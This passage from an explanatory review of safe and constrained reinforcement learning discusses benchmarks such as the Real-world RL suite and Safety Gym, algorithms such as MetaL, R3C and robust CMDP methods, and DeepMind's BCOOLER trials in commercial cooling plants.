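| Four-legged robot | 998.71 | 787.73 | 268.01 | 280.75 |
| Humanoid | 934.0 | 102.92 | 1.28 | 1.27 |

Even at the easy level, D4PG lost 44% of its return on cart-pole and 89% on the humanoid. DMPO's return on the humanoid fell from 788.49 to 1.33. Testing one obstacle at a time would have greatly understated these losses.

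The "easy" setting changed the humanoid far more than the cart. The length of the cart's pole varied by at most 10% from its normal value, while the humanoid's joint damping, which resists movement, ranged from 0.6 to 0.8, six to eight times its listed default of 0.1. This may partly explain the humanoid's collapse.

The combined benchmark also left out the safety constraints and the competing goals, so the collapse shows that the algorithms are fragile but doesn't show that they behave unsafely. A humanoid with a return near 1 has failed to walk, but it could have either fallen or stood still. The suite's code lets users switch on constraints and delays together, but these results don't include such a test.

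The study also did not test explainability, because explanations are hard to judge objectively. In 2019 the researchers had suggested asking people how well they understood the aim of a policy's actions.

D4PG and DMPO had no special way to handle these difficulties. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) presents Sampled MuZero, a different kind of algorithm that plans ahead with a learned model. It clearly outperformed both earlier algorithms at all three levels, with especially strong results on the humanoid.

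### Safety Gym

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the OpenAI researchers Ray, Achiam and Amodei tested whether algorithms can learn to respect limits, which the 2020 study did not test. Their benchmark, Safety Gym, has 18 environments with constraints. In each, one of three simulated robots must reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving obstacles. The layout changes every episode, so the robot cannot memorise a safe route.

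Safety Gym keeps reward and cost separate. OpenAI's post announcing the release, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that receives a penalty for each collision. As with RCPO, researchers would choose an acceptable collision rate and let the algorithm adjust the penalty.

Each environment reports a separate cost for each kind of hazard, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues advise. However, Ray and colleagues combined all hazards into one constraint in their own tests, which allowed an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. They measured the final policy's return and cost, and the average cost over all of training. The last measure matters because two algorithms can end with equally safe policies after very different numbers of accidents.

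The table compares PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs, with two constrained methods, CPO and a version of PPO with a learned penalty weight. Overshoot is how far the average cost exceeds the limit, or zero when the limit is met. All figures are relative to PPO and averaged over the 18 environments.

| Algorithm | Return | Overshoot | Cost over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
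| PPO with learned weight | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The learned weight removed nearly all the overshoot but lost about three quarters of the return. CPO kept more of the return but exceeded the limit by a wide margin, contrary to the earlier results of Achiam and colleagues. On the four-legged robot, PPO with a learned weight earned almost no return, so its low cost there was not impressive.

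Dulac-Arnold and colleagues reasonably describe their constraints as richer and more varied than Safety Gym's, which mostly concern where a robot goes. Theirs also cover joint speeds, contact forces and dangerous falls. But Safety Gym provides better evidence about safety, because its agents were trained to meet a limit.

Ray and colleagues also address an objection that applies to both benchmarks, which is that people can specify costs badly, just as they can rewards. They answer that programs can learn costs from human judgements, and suggest that such costs may carry over between tasks better than rewards do. For example, a rule against hitting people is relevant whatever a robot is building. Their experiments do not test this conjecture.

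Later benchmarks have kept Safety Gym's approach but differ on how much cost is acceptable, so the same policy can pass one test and fail another. *CRAX* (2026) still counts a policy as safe if its cost per episode is below 25, whereas *SB-TRPO* (2025), which includes RCPO in its comparison, sets the tolerance to zero.

### Which obstacles have eased

Researchers still cite the 2019 list, but recent work has narrowed it or questioned how to test it. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) concentrate on two difficulties, which are too little interaction with the real system and changes large enough to require a new version of the program. They note that deep RL has tended to succeed where neither applies. One of their examples is a program that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo after practising in the game itself, where crashes are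 harmless. They are mainly concerned with systems that deal with people, such as health apps, which someone can delete after a few badly timed messages. They consider both difficulties unsolved for such systems.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, object to the usual practice of training a policy and then freezing it. They argue that a program should keep learning after deployment if it still receives a reward signal and the world is too complex to master beforehand. One of their examples is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers collect data for a new version every two hours or less. With this approach it made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Another example is Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders, which learns from live results and brought in more than $30 million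 of extra revenue a year.

For these companies, limited samples are no longer much of an obstacle. But an overheated data centre does far more harm than a bad code suggestion, which wastes only a moment of a programmer's time. Continual learning also makes the safety challenge permanent, because the program never stops experimenting. Lyft's engineers acknowledged that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and ran extensive trials before releasing theirs worldwide.

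In *Gym4ReaL*, Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues (2025) criticise the Real-world RL suite for adding some real-world difficulties to virtual robots without addressing real problems. Their alternative simulates six practical tasks, including running a dam, a lift and a small electricity grid. On the dam, PPO avoided overflows much better than simple rules. On the grid, it earned more than the rules, but its results varied widely. These tasks are closer to real applications, but they are still simulations. The dam task also treats overflow risk as one more term in the reward, which is a step back from the separate constraints in the 2020 suite.

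The clearest progress in cooling has been in learning from logged data. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites energy savings of 14–21% at a working data centre from a policy trained this way, but lists limited samples, safe exploration and explainability as remaining problems. A 2025 robotics review, *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems*, also lists the need for data and unsafe exploration among the main obstacles.

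Google's data centre cooling is weaker evidence for real-world RL than its fame suggests. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as a confirmed use of RL, because no public primary source shows that an RL controller, rather than a predictive one, ran the cooling. The survey does include the live trials in commercial buildings that Mankowitz and others reported in 2022.

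## Badly set limits, changing machines and live cooling plants

RCPO assumes that some policy can meet the limit and that the deployed machine behaves like the one used in training. Mankowitz and his DeepMind colleagues dropped these assumptions one at a time in two 2020 papers, both using simulated robots. In 2022, a much larger team faced both problems at once in two working cooling plants and handled them with other methods.

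### When no policy can meet the limit

People often set a limit without knowing whether any policy can meet it. Calian and colleagues give the example of a product manager who wants to improve one measure without letting another drop by "approximately X%", where X is often inaccurate. If the limit is infeasible, λ in RCPO keeps rising until the policy no longer performs the task, and it still breaks the limit.

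For many limits this is the wrong choice, because a violation is undesirable but not catastrophic. Using more energy than planned is wasteful, for instance, but it may allow smoother or faster control. Calian and colleagues therefore treat the limit as soft. Their algorithm, MetaL, keeps RCPO's rule but lets training change the size of λ's steps:

λ ← max(0, λ + α · exp(m) · (C − β)),

where α is a fixed step size and m is a number that the algorithm adjusts. Each round of training has four steps.

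1. Take the cost C from recent episodes and update λ.
2. Split a batch of past experience into a training part and a validation part.
3. Update the critic and the actor on the training part, using the new λ in the reward r − λc.
4. Measure the critic's prediction error on the validation part, and shift m in the direction that reduces this error.

The last step uses a "meta-gradient", a gradient that tunes a setting of the learning algorithm instead of the policy itself.

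The size of each change in m depends partly on exp(m) × (C − β). When the limit is feasible, the excess cost is large at first, m rises and λ changes quickly. λ slows down as the cost approaches the limit. When the limit is infeasible, the excess never disappears, but m fell in the experiments, probably because a rising λ keeps making the penalised reward worse than the critic predicted, and slowing λ down reduces that error. As m falls, exp(m) shrinks towards zero, and so do the steps of both λ and m. λ then barely changes, and the policy collects as much reward as it can at that level of penalty.

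MetaL therefore does not test whether a limit is feasible. λ settles because a changing penalty is hard to predict, and it may settle at a value where the policy still breaks the limit. Whoever uses the policy has to check afterwards whether it stays within the limit.

Calian and colleagues tested MetaL on four tasks from the Real-world RL suite, with some limits that a policy could meet and some that it could not. They compared it with plain D4PG, D4PG with RCPO's rule, and fixed penalty weights. Each step counts as 1 if it breaks the constraint and 0 otherwise, so overshoot is roughly the share of steps in violation beyond the share allowed. Each unit of overshoot lowers the score by 1,000 points. The figures are averages over eight random seeds and all tasks and limits. The last column shows the score recalculated from the rounded figures with a heavier deduction.

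| Agent | Return | Overshoot | Score at 1,000 | Score at 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4PG, no constraint | 927.66 | 0.49 | 433 | −1,032 |
| MetaL | 921.16 | 0.24 | 678 | −39 |
| RCPO-style agent | 648.42 | 0.17 | 479 | −32 |
| Fixed weight 0.1 | 906.76 | 0.27 | 641 | −173 |
| Fixed weight 1 | 684.30 | 0.17 | 512 | 4 |

MetaL halved the overshoot of plain D4PG and lost less than 1% of its return. The RCPO-style agent reduced overshoot further but lost 30% of the return. On the most lenient settings, where the limits were feasible, MetaL and the RCPO-style agent performed about equally well.

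MetaL's lead depends on the size of the penalty for violations. It earned 272.74 points more than the RCPO-style agent but overshot by 0.07 more, so the RCPO-style agent scores higher if the penalty exceeds about 3,900 points per unit of overshoot (272.74 ÷ 0.07). The agent with a fixed weight of 1 scores higher than MetaL once the penalty exceeds about 3,400 points per unit.

Calian and colleagues chose a weight of 1,000 because that is the highest possible return. An episode has 1,000 steps worth at most one point each, so in their score an extra step in violation counts the same as losing one step of perfect performance. With a weight of 3,900, it would count the same as losing about four. A weight of 1,000 may be reasonable for wasted energy, but if a violation could damage equipment or injure somebody, even four lost steps would be a small penalty.

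The fixed weight of 0.1 came within 40 points of MetaL overall. However, it failed completely on the humanoid in the most lenient setting.

### When the machine differs from the training model

A policy can also break a sensible limit because the machine has changed. Mankowitz and colleagues trained RCPO-style agents that met their limits on ten simulated tasks, then altered the machines, for example by lengthening a limb, without retraining the agents. As the changes grew, returns fell and the agents overshot their limits by more.

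Their remedy, R3C (for "robust return, robust constraint"), builds on a 2019 paper in which Mankowitz and other colleagues trained policies for the worst-case return, and extends the same treatment to limits. If P is a set of possible models of how the machine moves, the problem is to

maximise the lowest R(π) over P, subject to the highest C(π) over P ≤ β.

The model with the lowest return may not have the highest cost. The theory also lets the worst model change at every step, so a pole could be heavy at one step and light at the next. This is more pessimistic than any real machine requires, but it means the critics can be trained by looking only one step ahead.

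In training, the robot always acts in the standard simulator. At each step, the program also computes the next state that the same action would have produced on each of the other machines in the set. One critic learns from the next state with the lowest predicted reward, and the other from the next state with the highest predicted cost. The penalty weight responds to the worst-case cost. The method therefore needs a simulator that can run the same action on several versions of the machine, which a real plant cannot do.

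Each training set held three values of one physical property, including the standard one. Mankowitz and colleagues tested the policies on nine or ten other values per task. The table shows averages over six tasks and five seeds.

| Worst case applied to | D4PG return | D4PG overshoot | DMPO return | DMPO overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (RCPO-style) | 673.21 | 0.18 | 598.75 | 0.19 |
| Return only | 707.79 | 0.17 | 686.13 | 0.19 |
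| Cost only | 684.30 | 0.11 | 673.98 | 0.12 |
| Both (R3C) | 734.45 | 0.10 | 752.47 | 0.10 |

Planning for the worst return did almost nothing to keep policies within their limits. A policy that still performs well on an altered machine may break its limits there just as often, so the agent also needs to plan for the worst cost. The gain in return is less certain for D4PG than for DMPO, since the reported spreads for D4PG (about 78 points for R3C and 93 for the RCPO-style agent) exceed the difference between the averages.

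R3C's overshoot of 0.10 means its policies still broke limits on some test machines. The choice of training set probably explains part of this, since 39 of the 55 test values lie outside the range used in training. The two-legged robot, for example, was trained with torso lengths from 0.30 to 0.34 but tested with lengths from 0.42 to 0.57. Worst-case training still helped outside the training range, though without any guarantee that it would.

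A wider set would cover more machines but make the policies more cautious. On the two-legged robot with varying thigh lengths, the robust policies stayed well below the constraint limit, and Mankowitz and colleagues warn that such solutions may be too conservative. A softer variant of D4PG, which uses the average return over the set instead of the worst, had a return of 723.11 and an overshoot of 0.12, close to R3C, but it did worse when the machine changed a lot. The researchers picked the sets by hand and say this is common practice, because engineers often know which parts of a machine are likely to vary.

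### Weak points in the theory of R3C

Mankowitz and colleagues prove that their critics converge when the policy and λ stay fixed, but not that the whole algorithm converges. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, Sun, He and colleagues (2024) trace this gap to R3C's standard policy update, which does not account for the possibility that the worst machine may change when the policy does.

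Sun and colleagues propose a method also called RCPO, though it is a different algorithm from the 2018 one. At each iteration it estimates the worst-case machine for the current policy, makes a small change to the policy to raise the worst-case return, and then moves to the nearest policy predicted to meet the worst-case limit. They prove bounds for each iteration, but the bound on "improvement" only restricts how far the return can fall. If γ is 0.99 and δ, the permitted size of an update, is 0.01, this bound allows a drop of more than 100,000, although the return cannot exceed 100. In practice the method did better than this bound suggests. On a small grid with slippery ice, it met the limit, unlike two comparison methods. Sun and colleagues did not compare it with R3C.

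A more basic problem is that strong duality, the property that justifies searching for the right penalty weight λ, can fail when the machine is uncertain. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*. Strong duality means that choosing the policy first and λ second gives the same best value as choosing them in the opposite order. It holds in an ordinary CMDP under mild conditions.

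Their counterexample has two states. The program earns reward in the first and credit towards its constraint in the second, and one action moves it from the first to the second with an uncertain probability. The worst case for the reward is that the action usually moves the program, while the worst case for the constraint is that it seldom does. No single machine can behave both ways, but the robust problem has to allow for both. A penalty-weight method may therefore miss the best permissible policy, although Ma and colleagues note that the result does not rule out such methods succeeding.

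Their own algorithm has no λ. If the policy breaks a limit by more than a small tolerance, the next update reduces that violation. Otherwise the algorithm stores the policy and searches for one with a higher return. They prove that it approaches the best permissible policy, but an error remains that grows with the width of the uncertainty set and does not shrink with more training. An early version of the paper omitted this error, and a discussion among reviewers revealed it. The tests use a small grid and a simple car simulation, so they show little about large machines.

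Choosing the set of models remains a matter of judgement. *Fuz-RL* (2026) divides the set into levels according to how far each model is from the standard one, which allows finer distinctions than a single boundary, but somebody still has to decide how far the outermost level extends.

### Live trials in two cooling plants

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) applied RL to real cooling equipment in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. Mankowitz is the last of the paper's 36 authors, who came from DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, which supplies building controls. The two sites were a chiller plant serving several buildings on a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

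Each trial lasted three months. The learning program, BCOOLER, and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days, so that both ran under similar weather and demand. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each change of controller and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site. The comparison was fairly demanding because engineers had tuned Trane's controller before the trials. The savings were larger in cool weather and at low load, when the equipment had capacity to spare and the program had more choices.

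BCOOLER filtered out actions that it predicted would break a limit, and used no learned penalty weight. Luo and colleagues found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values" for soft constraints, the difficulty RCPO addresses. But they also had 59 limits on the settings and 24 on sensor readings, and judged that a policy network would need careful tuning to satisfy them all. They do not report trying RCPO or MetaL.

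Every five minutes it generated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps, that obeyed all 59 limits on settings. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use and the constrained sensor readings for the next 15 minutes. The program discarded any combination for which

average prediction + standard deviation > limit,

where the standard deviation measures how much the ten networks disagree. As an invented example, suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F. A combination with a prediction of 44.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 passes, because the sum is 44.7. One with a prediction of 44.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8 fails. From the remainder, the program usually chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, adjusted for uncertainty. About 5% of the time it tried a promising one that the networks were less sure about,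 in order to learn more.

This filter is stricter in form than a CMDP's limit because it applies to the highest predicted reading in the period, so lower readings at other times cannot offset it. However, it depends on accurate predictions, and at first these were poor. The old controller had nearly always used the same settings, so the networks learned to ignore them and predict from the weather and the load. Their average error looked fine, but the researchers found the fault by checking the networks against facts that engineers already knew, such as that two chillers use more energy than one when demand is low. As part of the fix, they trained the networks only on data that BCOOLER had generated, even though they had about ten times as much from the old controller.

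The networks forecast only 15 minutes ahead, but no chiller was allowed to switch on or off more than once in two hours. The number of chillers to run was therefore set by hand-written rules.

### Limits, overrides and wear in practice

BCOOLER met the limits on sensor readings most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. Both sometimes failed, partly because some limits were too tight for any controller to meet. The facility managers had never had to write their limits as formulas before, and some of the limits contradicted each other. The filter sometimes ruled out every action, and BCOOLER's limits sometimes forbade sensible actions that the old controller took.

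Calian and colleagues designed MetaL for badly set limits like these, and it would have settled on a compromise by itself. BCOOLER instead returned control to the old system when it had no permissible action, and the researchers traced the conflict and relaxed the limits together with Trane. This took a lot of time, but people who knew the plant decided which limits could be relaxed.

The operators had several other safeguards. BCOOLER could act only after an operator had switched it on. Trane or the researchers could switch it off at any time, and Trane then had to switch it back on by hand. The plant reverted to the old controller automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount. The building's own control system also checked each action and could change it before it reached the equipment.

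The machines also changed over time. Dirt and mineral deposits made the chillers less efficient over months, cleaning restored them at once, and temperature sensors drifted until somebody recalibrated them. BCOOLER retrained every day on the latest data, whereas R3C plans for a worst case. In one result that Luo and colleagues describe as a success, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor, which had a limit of 45°F, so the program learned to set the chiller to 47°F. This saved energy safely if the chiller's sensor was the faulty one. If the main sensor was reading too low, the water was warmer than the limit allowed, and the filter could not detect this.

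Seven of the nine obstacles from 2019 appeared in some form. The program had to learn from logs, with only about 300 new samples a day. It chose 12 settings from 50 sensor readings, under many limits, on equipment that changed. It had a minute to decide, and some actions had effects that lasted for weeks. Unclear goals were less of a problem because the reward was simply low energy use, but the limits were also hard to specify. Luo and colleagues do not list explainability among their challenges. The trials were too short to test which of their many adjustments mattered, so the savings are evidence for the whole system and not for any one part.

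*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the trials as two field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* credits Zhan and colleagues (2025) with a later saving of 14–21% at a working data centre. That is higher than BCOOLER's saving, but the sites were different, so it does not show that their method is better. The same paper reports that critics faulted Google's well-known 2016 figure of a 40% cut in cooling energy for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

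Newer methods also measure safety in finer detail. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* describes one that checks each server rack instead of assuming a uniform room temperature, since an acceptable average can hide a hot spot. Much of this development still happens in simulation. According to *LC-Opt*, testing new control strategies on a live supercomputer worth millions of dollars is infeasible and too expensive.
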